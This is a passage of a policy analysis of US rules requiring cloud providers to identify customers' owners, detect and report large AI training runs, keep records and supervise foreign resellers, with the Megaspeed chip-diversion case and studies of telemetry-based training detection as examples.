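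Start-ups with outside investors would find it hard to say who owns or controls them. Suppose a venture capital fund owns 30 percent of an AI start-up, and a hundred investors from a dozen countries have money in the fund. Probably none of them indirectly owns 25 percent of the start-up. The fund's manager may have substantial control, depending on the rights the fund negotiated. The start-up's lawyers could settle this in an hour or two, which is reasonable before a contract for a thousand chips but excessive before renting a test server.

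The objection therefore applies mainly to the proposal's lack of a size limit. It would be much weaker against a rule that required ownership checks only above a certain amount of computing, and providers would not need to sort American companies from foreign ones first.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed International, a cloud company in Singapore, shows how much each test can miss. Megaspeed and its affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025, according to a Bloomberg count cited in *Swiftdata, owner of Nvidia-linked Megaspeed, lists address occupied by interior design firm* (Liang, 2026). US authorities began investigating the company in late 2024. According to The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed* (2026), the company allegedly bought chips under the guise of equipping data centers in Southeast Asia and routed them to Chinese customers.

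Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In a December 2025 statement, partly reproduced in China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026), it said that inspections by the Bureau of Industry and Security, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had found no evidence of illicit transfers. But Tan (2026) reports in *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports* that the Malaysian government denies having cleared the company. In November 2026 Megaspeed's director said it had hired a US law firm to review its compliance and check its chips, according to Cheong (2026) in *Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to review export control compliance*.

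On November 23, 2026, the US Commerce Department moved to add Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, having formally found a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that Commerce doesn't say in the rule that any diversion took place.

Some of Megaspeed's ownership records are public, and Liang traced them through Singapore's register. Megaspeed used to be called 7Road International, which Bloomberg described as a spinoff of a Chinese gaming business. In March 2023 it took its present name and its ownership passed to Huang Le Limited, which shares a name with Megaspeed's managing director at the time. That November, a newly formed Singapore company, Swiftdata, became the sole shareholder. Swiftdata and Megaspeed have the same sole director.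 Liang visited Swiftdata's registered address in November 2026 and found an interior design firm, whose co-founder had never heard of Swiftdata.

An American provider that applied the 25 percent test to Megaspeed would have found Swiftdata in minutes. Since Swiftdata is a company, the provider would then have had to trace its owners until it reached individuals. The shared director would probably have counted as having substantial control, so the provider would have recorded his name too. An address that belongs to somebody else is a fair reason to ask more questions, though small companies often register at an address where they don't work.

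But shareholders seem to have supplied very little of Megaspeed's money. In 2023 the company had assets of $32.9 million and liabilities of $22.9 million, so the owner's equity was about $10 million. A year later, both assets and liabilities were almost $3 billion. Lenders, suppliers or customers who paid in advance must have financed nearly all the growth, and an ownership test doesn't cover any of them.

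Some of those links have appeared in other records. Cheong and Liang (2026), in *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*, found that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, had pledged equipment and other assets to Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company owned by the Chinese internet group Alibaba. The agreement, which dates from June 2024 and was still active in November 2026, lets Apex claim the assets if Speedmatrix fails to meet certain obligations. This is a documented financial tie, but a claim on equipment doesn't give a creditor shares in a company or necessarily any control over it. Culper Research, an investment firm, alleged in May 2026 that Alibaba may have sent billions of dollars through Apex to pay for Megaspeed's chips. Culper stood to profit if Nvidia's share price fell, so its allegation needs independent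 support.

The most relevant report is from the New York Times, cited in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026), that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips in a Johor data center on behalf of Alibaba. If the report is correct, the parent test in the 2026 remote-access rule would give a clear answer for Speedmatrix's customer. Alibaba is headquartered in Hangzhou, so an operator that serves it above the limit needs a license, regardless of who owns Megaspeed. Applied to Megaspeed itself, the same test might go no further than Swiftdata in Singapore.

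The building's owner may be badly placed to carry out that test. Speedmatrix brings its own servers and chips into rented data centers, so the landlord supplies space and power and may never deal with the company whose software is running. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October 2026 that Nvidia had "counted every one" of Megaspeed's chips, according to *Nvidia CEO says ties with Megaspeed were normal* (2026). That count can show that the chips are in Malaysia, but not who is using them over the internet.

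The 50 percent tests would have found nothing before November 2026 unless one of Megaspeed's owners was already on a list. They are more useful now that Swiftdata, Megaspeed and Apex are on the Entity List, but the suspension of the affiliates rule limits them. Megaspeed's 2024 accounts record seven subsidiaries. The seven newly listed companies include Megaspeed itself, its parent and Apex, so at most four of the subsidiaries are listed. The restrictions won't automatically apply to any others that still exist until the affiliates rule returns.

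*The 'Red Flags' Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed* (Ganguly, 2026) adds that corporate records connect Megaspeed to past Chinese state investment through a network of other companies. All three tests concern current ownership, so an investor that has sold its entire stake doesn't count. Still, a history like this would give a provider good reason to examine the current owners more closely.

### Verdict

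Cloud providers don't ordinarily ask a business who owns it, so collecting and verifying information about individual owners would both be new. Existing sanctions screening fills only a small part of this gap. Collecting names on a signed form would take little effort for each customer but would be tedious across all of them. Providers could verify the named people with the same methods used for individual customers. Verifying that the form leaves nobody out is often impossible, and banks aren't required to do it either. Ownership checks would help AI oversight little, since the largest developers' subsidiaries may have no individual owner to report.

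Providers probably learn the corporate parent of most customers who negotiate large contracts, and of few others. They verify this information selectively at best. The 2026 remote-access rule effectively makes both collection and verification compulsory for data centers abroad that come near its limit, and the expense is a weak objection at that size. A customer at the limit pays about $17 million a year at the illustrative price used earlier. If a lawyer spent ten hours on its ownership at $400 an hour, the bill would be $4,000, or about 0.02 percent of that. The result would be reliable for a subsidiary that appears in its parent's accounts, but much less so for a company like Swiftdata.

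## Detecting and reporting large training runs

A provider can know who owns a customer without knowing what the customer is computing. It could ask customers whether they plan to train a large model, or infer the answer from how they use its chips. It could also have to report what it knows to the government. A 2024 California bill would have required providers to ask, and the 2024 proposed rule would have required them to report. Researchers have worked mostly on how to infer training from chip use. A provider that files every report it owes can still miss most large runs if it never asks its customers about them.

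### The size of a reportable run

Any of these duties needs a definition of "large". Order 14110 set the reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and California adopted the same number. At 40 percent of its full 16-bit speed, an H100 performs 4.0 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, or 3.1 × 10²¹ in 90 days. Reaching the threshold in that time would take about 32,500 chips. That is 70 million chip-hours, which would cost $175 million at an illustrative price of $2.50 per chip-hour.

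| H100s | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations at 40 percent |
|---|---|
| 760 (about the limit in the 2026 remote-access rule) | 10.5 years |
| 10,000 | 9.6 months |
| 32,500 | 90 days |
| 100,000 | 29 days |

A company that stayed at 760 chips would probably wear them out before it finished. With Nvidia's newer B200, it would need about 14,300 chips to finish in 90 days.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gives a higher figure of around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34 percent of full speed. By the arithmetic above, 38,000 would be enough at that speed. Either way, only a handful of customers rent this many.

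The calculation also assumes 16-bit numbers. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, and some developers now do much of their training with them, which could halve the number of chips needed. The threshold counts operations regardless of bit length, so a provider that knows only the chip-hours could misestimate the number of operations by a factor of two for this reason alone.

### Asking: California's SB 1047

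The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required operators of large computing clusters to have written procedures for any customer who used enough computing to train a "covered model". These included assessing whether a prospective customer intended to train one. The California State Assembly's analysis of an earlier version calls these "know your customer" requirements and says operators would also have had to be able to shut down any resources a customer was using to train an advanced model.

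The duty would have applied to American and foreign customers alike, so operators would not have had to tell them apart. But Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, and CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) lists it as failed. A year later Newsom signed a successor, SB 53, which sets guardrails on frontier model development, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). SB 53 regulates developers but omits the duties on cluster operators.

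A covered model was one that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train, at average market prices for cloud computing. The cost condition meant that a model could fall outside the law because chips had become cheaper, even though it was just as capable. At $2.50 an hour, the 32,500-chip run costs well over $100 million, but if the price fell below about $1.42, the same run would no longer count.

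The definition of a cluster had a different problem. It required very fast networking and a theoretical maximum of at least 10²⁰ operations a second, but didn't specify which type of calculation to use when measuring that speed. Reaching it takes about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision, about 50,000 at 8-bit precision, and about 25,000 at the higher speed Nvidia advertises for calculations in which half the numbers are zero. On the first two readings, a cluster of 32,500 H100s could train a covered model in three months and its operator would have no obligations. Order 14110 used the same threshold for a separate duty to report large clusters, and Heim and colleagues point out that some clusters capable of frontier training would fall below it.

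It is also unclear how much computing is "sufficient" to train a covered model, because that depends on how long the customer keeps the chips. Even 760 H100s are sufficient if the customer runs them for ten years. A workable rule would have to set a period, such as 90 days or the length of the contract.

Customers can lie, but it is hard to lie convincingly about an order this large. No competent salesperson would believe a company that ordered 32,500 chips with fast links between them for 90 days and said it wanted to host websites. A false answer in a signed contract also gives the provider a clear reason to cut the customer off. Asking works less well for smaller orders, where training is only one of several plausible uses.

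### What a provider can see

Heim and colleagues, including Egan, Heim's co-author on the 2023 paper, examined what providers already know about customers' work. They read the privacy policies of large and small providers and, between October 2023 and February 2024, interviewed six commercial providers.

| Kind of data | Examples | Do providers have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Billing | Number and type of chips, hours rented | Yes, and customers can hardly falsify it |
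| Cluster | Power use, traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance |
| Single machine | How busy the chips and their memory are | Some collect it, and others could |
| Content | Code, training data, training settings | No, by design |

Billing data gives an upper limit on how much a customer can have computed. If a customer rents 5,000 H100s for 90 days, the chips can perform at most about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, so the provider can rule out a run of 10²⁶ operations from this data alone. The limit reveals little about what a bigger customer did, who might have trained one large model or fifty small ones, or left half the chips idle.

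To narrow this down, the provider can look at how the chips behave. Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run to keep tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, with regular patterns of traffic between them and little traffic to the internet. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review for power engineers, similarly reports that training typically keeps thousands of chips at or near their rated power for days to months. Inference, the use of a finished model to answer requests, goes up and down with demand.

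The same review puts the utilization of chips in training at close to 80 percent, about twice the figure in the calculation above. The two percentages probably measure different things. Monitoring tools usually count a chip as busy whenever it is running a program, even while it waits for data from memory. The 40 percent figure is the number of operations a chip performs as a share of the maximum it could perform. A provider that used 80 percent in the calculation would report about twice as many operations as the customer had performed.

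A provider can't tell what a model is for or how capable it will be without reading the customer's code and data, which the provider's terms generally forbid. Heim and colleagues suggest that customers could eventually prove such facts themselves. Chips such as the H100 have a protected mode that hides code and data from the provider but can issue a signed statement about what ran. A customer might use this to prove how much computing a run used. Such proofs were still at the research stage when they wrote.

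### Can software recognize training?

Researchers have tested whether a program can use signals like these to tell training from other work. In an early effort, MIT released a dataset of more than 3,000 AI jobs from ordinary research computing, and classifiers built on it distinguished ten kinds of AI model with 95 percent accuracy. Heim and colleagues doubted that this would carry over to a commercial cloud, because the jobs were more uniform than real customers' work and ran on few types of hardware. Even a 5 percent error rate might be too high if each error meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

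In the largest recent test, described in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips report about themselves, including power, temperature and memory use. They collected the readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine chip models. The runs included training, inference, scientific computing, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. Their classifier correctly determined whether a run was training 98.2 percent of the time. It caught 98.9 percent of the training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the others. It was nearly as accurate with five seconds of data as with thirty.

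That false-alarm rate matters because most customers aren't training models. Suppose a provider ran the classifier on 1,000 customers, 50 of them training models. At these rates, it would correctly flag 49 of the 50 but also wrongly flag 29 of the other 950, so more than a third of its flags would be wrong. If the provider first excluded customers with fewer than 10,000 chips, perhaps 20 would be left, and it could resolve the occasional wrong flag with a phone call.

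The classifier also can't distinguish important training runs from trivial ones. Its training examples include small image-recognition models that a student might build in an afternoon. It only detects whether a chip is training a model, so the provider has to use its billing records to determine the scale of the run.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured power from outside the chip so that an inspector would not have to trust readings that the operator's software could alter. They clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200 and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on models it had not seen before. Training stood out mainly because it includes a step, absent from inference,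 in which the chip updates the model's weights. Memory speed limits that step, so the chip briefly draws less power.

A provider could not put a probe on every chip, so Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, examine whether one meter for a whole building could detect training. In a large run, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a regular pattern. Their method tracks that pattern even as it speeds up and slows down. With a meter that takes at least two readings a second, it detected at least 96 percent of training runs within five minutes, at a 1 percent false-alarm rate. However, all the data came from a simulation in which one job used 90 percent of the computing power. Other equipment with a similar pattern of power use would also trigger the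 detector.

All these results assume customers who aren't hiding anything, and detection rates can fall, sometimes sharply, when a customer disguises the work.

The bigger gap is scale, because none of these studies tested a real cluster of thousands of chips. Rahman and Tajdari used machines with up to eight chips, Gargiulo and Kulp used one chip, and Kimpson and colleagues simulated theirs. Rahman and Tajdari do cite measurements across Microsoft's Azure cloud that found systematic differences in power use between training and inference. A provider could probably recognize an undisguised frontier run, which is large and repetitive. The error rate in a commercial cloud is unknown, but providers have the data to measure it.

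Heim and colleagues would use a classifier to check what customers say. The provider would ask anyone with enough suitable hardware to declare the intended use, compare the declaration with the signals, and follow up when they didn't match. This is more sensible than relying on either method alone, because a wrong flag leads to a question that the customer can answer before the government hears of it.

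### Reporting: the 2024 proposed rule

The 2024 proposed rule would have required a US provider to report when it had "knowledge" of a covered transaction. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's definition, this meant any deal that a foreign person made, or that someone else made for them, if it "results or could result" in somebody training a covered model. The bureau gave four examples:

1. A foreign company signs an agreement to train a model on a US provider's machines, and the planned model meets the technical conditions. The provider has to report.
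2. A US company invests in a foreign one and pays partly in credits for its own cloud. It has reason to believe the foreign company will use them to train such a model, so it has to report.
3. A US company agrees to train a model for a foreign customer, and the plan falls short of the conditions. During training, it gets reason to believe the model will meet them after all. The transaction becomes reportable at that point.
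4. A US company trains a model for a foreign customer on machines in somebody else's building. The company doing the training reports, and the landlord doesn't have to.

In each example, the provider learns about the model from the deal itself or from work it does for the customer. None of the examples covers the harder case of a foreign customer who rents 40,000 H100s and doesn't say why. Those chips "could" train a covered model, so on a literal reading the provider would have to report every foreign customer of that size, including one that only runs a chatbot. On a narrower reading, it would report a customer only if it had some sign that the customer planned to train a covered model. The bureau asked the public which warning signs should create a presumption of training. The number of chips would be the obvious sign, and using it would have settled most of these cases.

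"Knowledge" meant much the same as in export law, so a provider could not safely have avoided it by telling its sales staff never to ask about AI. The proposal didn't explicitly require providers to monitor chips or buy a classifier, but each provider would have had to describe to Commerce the tools it used to detect covered training runs, which would have made it awkward to have none. An abuse deterrence program could not have exempted a provider from the reports.

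To be covered, a model had to meet the technical conditions of a "dual-use foundation model" or have other technical parameters of concern. It also had to have capabilities that could help with hacking or related activities, such as finding software flaws, tricking people into revealing passwords or spreading disinformation. A provider can't judge those capabilities from outside, so Commerce's solution was to publish technical conditions, possibly including an amount of computing, and treat any model that met them as covered.

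Commerce left those conditions to later notices, which it could update as the technology changed. The proposal contained no number, although Order 14110 had supplied 10²⁶ operations as a starting point. Leaving the number out was reasonable for a threshold that may need to change every year, but companies had to comment on a reporting duty without knowing how many customers it would cover. A threshold of 10²⁶ might cover a dozen customers, while one of 10²⁴, which a customer could reach with about 325 H100s in 90 days, could cover hundreds.

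A provider would have had 15 calendar days to report, starting from the transaction or from when it learned of it. It would have had another 15 to answer follow-up questions, and 15 to correct a mistake once it knew of one. Because signing an agreement could be the trigger, a report could reach Commerce before training began. That is a real advantage over counting operations as they happen. The contents came from several places:

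| Item in the report | Where the provider would get it |
|---|---|
| Name, address, payment, contact details, login addresses | Account records |
| Ultimate beneficial owner | The customer |
| Type of chip | Its own inventory |
| Estimated number of operations | Chip-hours and an estimate of speed |
| Start and completion dates | The contract roughly, the customer exactly |
| Other training practices | The customer |
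| How the customer stores and protects the trained model | Mostly the customer |
| Thefts of models or source code, and similar incidents, in the past four years | The customer |

Only the report's security questions address the risk of a model being stolen. A foreign developer with weak security could lose its model to hackers or a hostile government, so Commerce had a reason to ask these questions even about a customer it trusted.

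### Three runs that are hard to classify

A customer can fine-tune a finished model by training it further on new data, which usually takes far less computing than the original training. The 2024 proposal's definition of a training run is broad enough to include this. But if the original model took 2 × 10²⁶ operations and a Dutch company fine-tunes it with 10²², it is unclear whether the company is training a covered model. The fine-tuned model meets the technical conditions, but the company's share of the work could run on four H100s in 90 days, and a provider could not tell from four busy chips that such a model was involved.

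SB 1047 was clearer about fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a covered model produced a new covered model only if it took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. That many operations would take about 9,700 H100s running for 90 days. A provider would certainly notice a run of that size, but it could not tell from the chips which model the customer had started from.

Reinforcement learning makes training runs harder to detect. The model produces many attempts at a task and learns from their scores, so for much of the run the chips appear to be doing inference. Developers now use this method heavily to improve finished models. Rahman and Tajdari's list of training runs has no category for it, so their accuracy figure may not apply to these runs.

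**A run split between two providers.** Suppose a foreign developer needs 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations and gets half from each of two American providers. Each provides about 19,500 H100s for 90 days and can calculate that those chips will perform only 6 × 10²⁵ operations. The customer's plan is still legally covered, because the two transactions together result in the model, but neither provider has knowledge of a covered transaction to report unless the customer mentions the other half.

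Egan and Heim propose that providers share information to catch customers who split a training run between them. Heim and colleagues add that splitting helps less than it might seem to if the threshold is just above the current frontier. If the threshold is 10²⁶ operations, a customer who stays below it at each of two providers can't reach 2 × 10²⁶ in total, and a new generation of models typically needs about ten times the computing of the last. The customer would then need more than ten providers with huge clusters, and few such providers exist. This argument works for a threshold that rises with the frontier, but it is much weaker for one fixed at 10²⁶, which a 100,000-chip cluster can pass in a month.

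Splitting a training run across providers has also become technically easier. Chips in one run used to exchange results constantly, which is slow between distant sites, but newer training methods exchange them less often. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) concludes that these methods make parallel splitting significantly more feasible, though its authors are unsure how likely anyone is to try it. A provider might notice the volume of data going to another company's machines, but it would need that company's help to find out what the traffic was for.

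xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, opened its Colossus data center in 2024 with 100,000 H100 chips of its own. The company could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations there in about a month without any cloud provider knowing. Executive Order 14110, while it was in force, covered such runs by requiring developers to report their own large training runs.

Heim and colleagues acknowledge that a company that both provides computing and develops AI has little reason to report accurately on itself, and they suggest inspections and whistleblower protections. An outside power meter like the one Kimpson and colleagues simulated would be more useful at such a company than in a rented cluster, where the cloud provider already has readings it can trust. The reporting duty in the 2024 proposal would also not have covered a foreign company that owned its chips and rented only floor space and electricity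 in Virginia.

### Do providers have the information?

In April 2024, CCIA (2024) and ten other trade associations told Commerce in a joint letter that the reporting duty was "not practically implementable" because providers don't readily have access to information such as customers' training and cybersecurity practices.

That objection is correct for the last few rows of the table above. A provider knows how it protects its own buildings and storage, but not which of the customer's employees can copy the trained model or whether somebody stole an earlier one in 2022. The objection doesn't apply to the rest of the report, because providers have the account details, chip types and chip-hours from billing, and these identify who is training something large.

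Providers could also easily request the missing answers. A customer in this class is negotiating a contract worth more than $100 million, and a two-page questionnaire would hardly delay it. Certification is the harder problem, because the provider had to certify the whole report as "true, correct, and complete" and couldn't honestly do so for a customer's account of its own security. Commerce could have fixed this by letting the provider certify only its own data and attach the customer's signed answers.

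The associations also wanted Commerce to handle the AI reports in a separate rule and to limit them to customers from countries of concern, to avoid straining relations with allies. In hindsight, a separate rule was good advice, because the identity duties and the reports had different legal outcomes. The country limit would have spared a French developer the paperwork, but the duty to report would then have depended on identifying a customer's true parent company, which is often the hardest fact to establish.

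### The Stored Communications Act

The associations also asked how the reports would fit with the Stored Communications Act. They pointed out that the act prohibits cloud companies from disclosing customer records without legal process, such as a subpoena.

The strongest objection to the proposed reports comes from the Stored Communications Act. The act covers companies that offer storage or processing to the public over a network, so renting out AI chips very probably counts. It bars them from knowingly giving the government records about a customer, even records that reveal no content, unless an exception applies. Officials can get a customer's name, address, phone number, connection times, network addresses and means of payment with an administrative subpoena. The proposed reports would have contained nearly the same details. Congress had already decided how officials should get them,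 and the proposal would have replaced individual requests with a standing requirement to report them.

Commerce offered only its general assurance about privacy law. It had at least three better answers available.

The act allows disclosure with the customer's consent, so a provider could require consent in any contract above the threshold. A court might doubt that the consent is genuine if a regulation makes every American provider demand it. Still, a developer signing a nine-figure contract with legal advice is about as able to give genuine consent as any customer.

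Commerce could also have relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president require reports about transactions the Act covers. The Act would then conflict with another statute, and it isn't obvious which would prevail. Commerce would now need a new executive order to make this argument.

The simplest solution is to have the customer file the report, as Order 14110 required of American developers. The foreign developer would send its report to Commerce and give the provider a receipt, and the provider would refuse to start the job without one. The provider would then disclose nothing about its customer. This would also answer most of the complaint about missing information, because the customer has that information. Commerce would lose the provider's independent figures, but it could subpoena them when a report looked wrong.

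### Training for restricted parties

Export law has addressed AI training since May 13, 2025, when the Bureau of Industry and Security published its *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The statement covers AI models trained for parties headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country such as China. A company may need a license if it knows that such a model will be used for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. This can apply to a company that exports chips to a cloud provider, a company that transfers chips already abroad, and any "U.S. person" whose services support the training.

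That last category includes an American provider with a data center in Virginia, which the 2026 remote-access rule doesn't cover. The statement also sets no minimum number of chips. But it applies only if the provider knows that it is helping to train a model for a Chinese company and that the model will have a military-intelligence or weapons use. A provider might learn whom the model is for by asking, but it will rarely learn about such a use, because a language model for customer service and one for analyzing intercepted messages look the same from outside.

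The statement also warns that the bureau may put foreign companies on the Entity List for training such models even if they broke no rule. The law firm Arnold & Porter objects in *Rescind and Replace* (2025) that this threatens to punish parties who lacked the required knowledge. The criticism is fair with respect to predictability, since a data center in Malaysia could comply with every regulation and still lose its supply of chips. But the threat does give foreign operators a reason to ask questions that the law doesn't strictly require.

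The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), published the same day, suggests that chip sellers get a signed statement from any cloud provider that it isn't giving companies from these countries access to advanced chips for training AI models. It treats a provider that can't confirm its users aren't headquartered in China as a warning sign, and recommends extra scrutiny of data centers with at least 10 megawatts for such chips. Ten megawatts is enough for around 7,000 H100s, at about 1.4 kilowatts per chip including its share of the server and cooling. That is more than nine times the limit in the 2026 rule.

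Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Chip Guidance Signals Aggressive Enforcement on the Way Law Firms Say* (2025) cites the law firm Gibson Dunn, which concluded that the bureau expected more diligence from cloud providers as well as their suppliers. The guidance isn't a regulation, so ignoring it is not in itself illegal. But if a banned use later came to light, officials could point to the questions the provider had failed to ask.

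Except for recommender systems, the 2026 rule treats training a model and running one alike, so it avoids the problem of detecting training. Counting chips is much easier than proving what they are used for, but the rule also restricts customers who don't train models.

### Verdict

Sales staff probably ask some large customers what they plan to run, since they need to know which chips and network to offer. At most they ask only some, so a duty to ask every customer above a threshold and keep the answers would be new. It would also take little work, because so few customers rent on this scale.

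Cloud providers routinely record how many chips a customer uses and for how long, but they monitor how busy those chips are only in some cases. Using utilization data to identify training runs for a regulator would be new. Studies suggest it can work when the run isn't disguised, though nobody has published an error rate for a large commercial cluster.

Requiring cloud providers to report customers' training runs to the government would be new. The industry is right that providers lack some of the information they would have to report and that the Stored Communications Act is an obstacle to disclosing the rest. Both objections would be much weaker if customers reported their own runs and providers checked those reports against their own chip counts. Such a rule would still miss runs on chips that developers own and most split runs.

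## Keeping records, supervising resellers and answering to the government

A cloud provider that asks suspicious customers for identity documents can stop at any time without having to explain why. The 2024 proposed rule would have required it to write the check into a formal program, keep the results, report its failures to the Commerce Department every year, and pay a penalty if it stopped. It would also have had to make its foreign resellers do the same.

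### Records

The Bureau of Industry and Security wanted providers to keep four things for each foreign customer and foreign beneficial owner:

- all the identifying details the provider obtained;
- a copy or description of any document it relied on;
- the methods and results of any other checks;
- an explanation of how it resolved any substantive discrepancy.

For example, if a customer's passport has the name Müller and their payment card has Mueller, the provider would note that these are two spellings of the same name.

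The provider would keep these records for at least two years after the customer closed the account or last used it, so that investigators had time to ask for them. If a hacker rented a server for a weekend and the victim discovered the break-in eight months later, the police would still have at least sixteen months to get the records.

Two years is fairly short. India requires five years for cloud customers, and US banks keep identity details for five years after an account closes. Google, however, keeps the documents from its payment checks for only 90 days. Providers probably already keep names, addresses and payments for more than two years, because tax and accounting rules require companies to keep invoices. The new requirement is to keep evidence of how they verified each customer.

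Dated login records could be the largest part of what providers would have to keep. Read literally, the proposed rule would require a provider to keep some login records for twelve years if a foreign company remained a customer for ten. Many businesses run software that logs in thousands of times a day, so Commerce could have saved a lot of storage by setting a shorter limit for these records.

It is also unclear what happens to an account that a customer abandons but never closes. If the two-year period runs from the last use, the provider might delete the customer's record while the account is still open. If somebody logged in a year later, the provider would no longer know whom it had verified. The bureau asked the public whether providers should collect the details again in that case.

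The Internet Infrastructure Coalition objected that providers would need extra secure systems to hold sensitive data for years after customers had left. This is a good objection to storing passport scans, but the proposal also allowed a written description. A note that a Dutch passport was valid and matched a selfie on March 3 would be of little use to a thief. The rule would also have limited access to employees who needed the records for their work, and called for encryption or similar protection.

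### Certification and inspection

Each provider would have had to file a form with Commerce describing its customer identification program (CIP) and recertify the program every year. The form would have covered how the provider verifies identity, learns about new owners and detects hacking. The provider would also have had to report how many customers it had and how many employees worked on IaaS, and list all its foreign resellers. A new provider, even a two-person web host, would have had to file before opening its first foreign account. It would not have had to wait for approval, though Commerce asked the public whether it should approve every program.

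Each year, the provider would certify that it had reviewed the program and updated it for new services and threats. It would also have to notify Commerce if it made a material change to its verification methods between filings. That could be a nuisance, since fraud teams change their checks whenever they notice a new trick. Some providers would probably describe their methods vaguely so that no change would count as material.

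The most useful item on the form is the number of accounts held by foreign customers whose identity the provider has not verified. For each account, the provider would have to give the date it was opened, the plan for verifying the customer, and the date the provider would close the account if the plan failed. It would also have to explain how it would keep that customer from opening another.

In a normal year this number should be small, because providers would verify customers before opening accounts. It could be much larger in the first year because, according to the preamble, providers would also collect details from existing customers. A provider that had opened 500,000 foreign accounts after a card match and a phone code might have to list nearly all of them, unless Commerce accepted those tests as verification.

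A low number could mean that a provider checks carefully, or that it accepts almost anything as proof. Commerce would have had to read the number together with the description of the methods, and sometimes order an audit, which the proposal allowed. Even so, these would have been the first systematic figures on how well US cloud companies know their customers, and Commerce's 2021 request for comment had produced none.

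Commerce could also demand a provider's written program at any time, and the provider would have ten calendar days to supply it. The department would point out any shortcomings and set a deadline for fixing them. It would decide whom to assess and how often, depending on risk.

According to the Internet Infrastructure Coalition, Commerce expected two full-time employees to monitor compliance. At the department's upper estimate of 1,837 providers, each employee would have to review more than 900 programs a year, or nearly four every working day, not counting the foreign resellers'. Most forms would go unread until something went wrong, but they would still be of some use then, because investigators would have a signed statement of what the provider had promised to do.

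No US agency is known to routinely inspect the large providers' identity checks today. Private auditors examine the providers' data security, and the Treasury can demand records about a possible sanctions violation.

### The chain of responsibility for resellers

A foreign reseller typically buys cloud capacity from an American provider and sells it on to local customers, with support in their language and bills in their currency. The provider may have no contract with the people who use the servers. The proposal dealt with this by making the provider responsible for the reseller's checks. For a Brazilian reseller with 3,000 customers, it would work like this:

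1. The reseller writes and runs its own CIP. Nearly all its customers are foreign from the American point of view, so it has to verify nearly all of them.
2. The American provider keeps a copy of the reseller's program and gives it to Commerce within ten calendar days of a request.
3. The provider collects the reseller's answers to the certification form and files them every year.
4. If the provider gets evidence that the reseller has no working program, or isn't making a good-faith effort to prevent hacking, it has to act against the reseller.

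The ten-day deadline is easy to meet because the provider must already have the copy. The proposed text specifies calendar days, although *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, a law firm's summary by Slack, Duffy and colleagues, gives the deadline as ten business days.

The preamble and the binding text set different deadlines for ending the relationship. Suppose the provider receives evidence on March 1 that the Brazilian reseller verifies nobody. Under the preamble, the provider must end the relationship within 30 days, by March 31. Under the binding text, it must immediately "take steps to close" the reseller's account, but the 30 days begin only when it knows that the reseller hasn't fixed the problem. If it learns that on April 15, it has until May 15 to end the relationship. The binding text's rule is more sensible, although it oddly requires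 the provider to start closing an account while giving its owner time to improve.

Either way, the reseller's honest customers would suffer. A hospital in São Paulo, for example, might have a month to move its patient records because the reseller failed to check another customer. The provider could take on these customers directly, but would then have to verify them itself.

The proposal had a gentler procedure for resellers that failed to report large training runs. The provider would first ask the reseller for proof that it had complied or corrected the failure, and would suspend service if the failure continued. The provider could resume service once the reseller gave adequate assurances. Commerce could have used the same steps for identification failures.

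Commerce asked commenters about the "contractual difficulties" of ending a relationship with a reseller that doesn't comply. These difficulties look manageable. AWS's standard customer agreement has long let either side terminate if the other commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it within 30 days of notice, and it lets AWS act faster to comply with the law. Large resellers often negotiate separate contracts, many of them confidential, but providers would have had up to a year to change those.

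### Whose customers are they?

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition made a different complaint, that resellers would have to give customer information to the companies that own the servers, which could use it to take the customers for themselves. Customer lists are among a reseller's most valuable assets, and the server owner often has no reason to hold the customers' contact or payment details.

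The complaint is partly right. The proposal lets the reseller keep its customers' names and identity records, but the provider would still collect the number of customers, a description of the reseller's markets and details of each unverified account. This information would interest a provider that also sells directly to the public. Resellers could have avoided sharing it by filing the form with Commerce themselves.

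The coalition also wanted a clearer definition of a reseller. Suppose a company rents servers from AWS and sells an accounting program that runs on them. Its customers can use the program but can't install their own software, so the company isn't selling IaaS. The proposed definition of a reseller account also suggests that the company isn't a reseller, since it covers only accounts set up to offer "those products", meaning IaaS, to others. The coalition feared that cautious companies would read the definition more broadly, which Commerce could have resolved by adding a sentence.

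Resellers based in the United States would have counted as providers, with their own duties to identify customers. They could have adopted their supplier's identification program by agreement instead of writing one.

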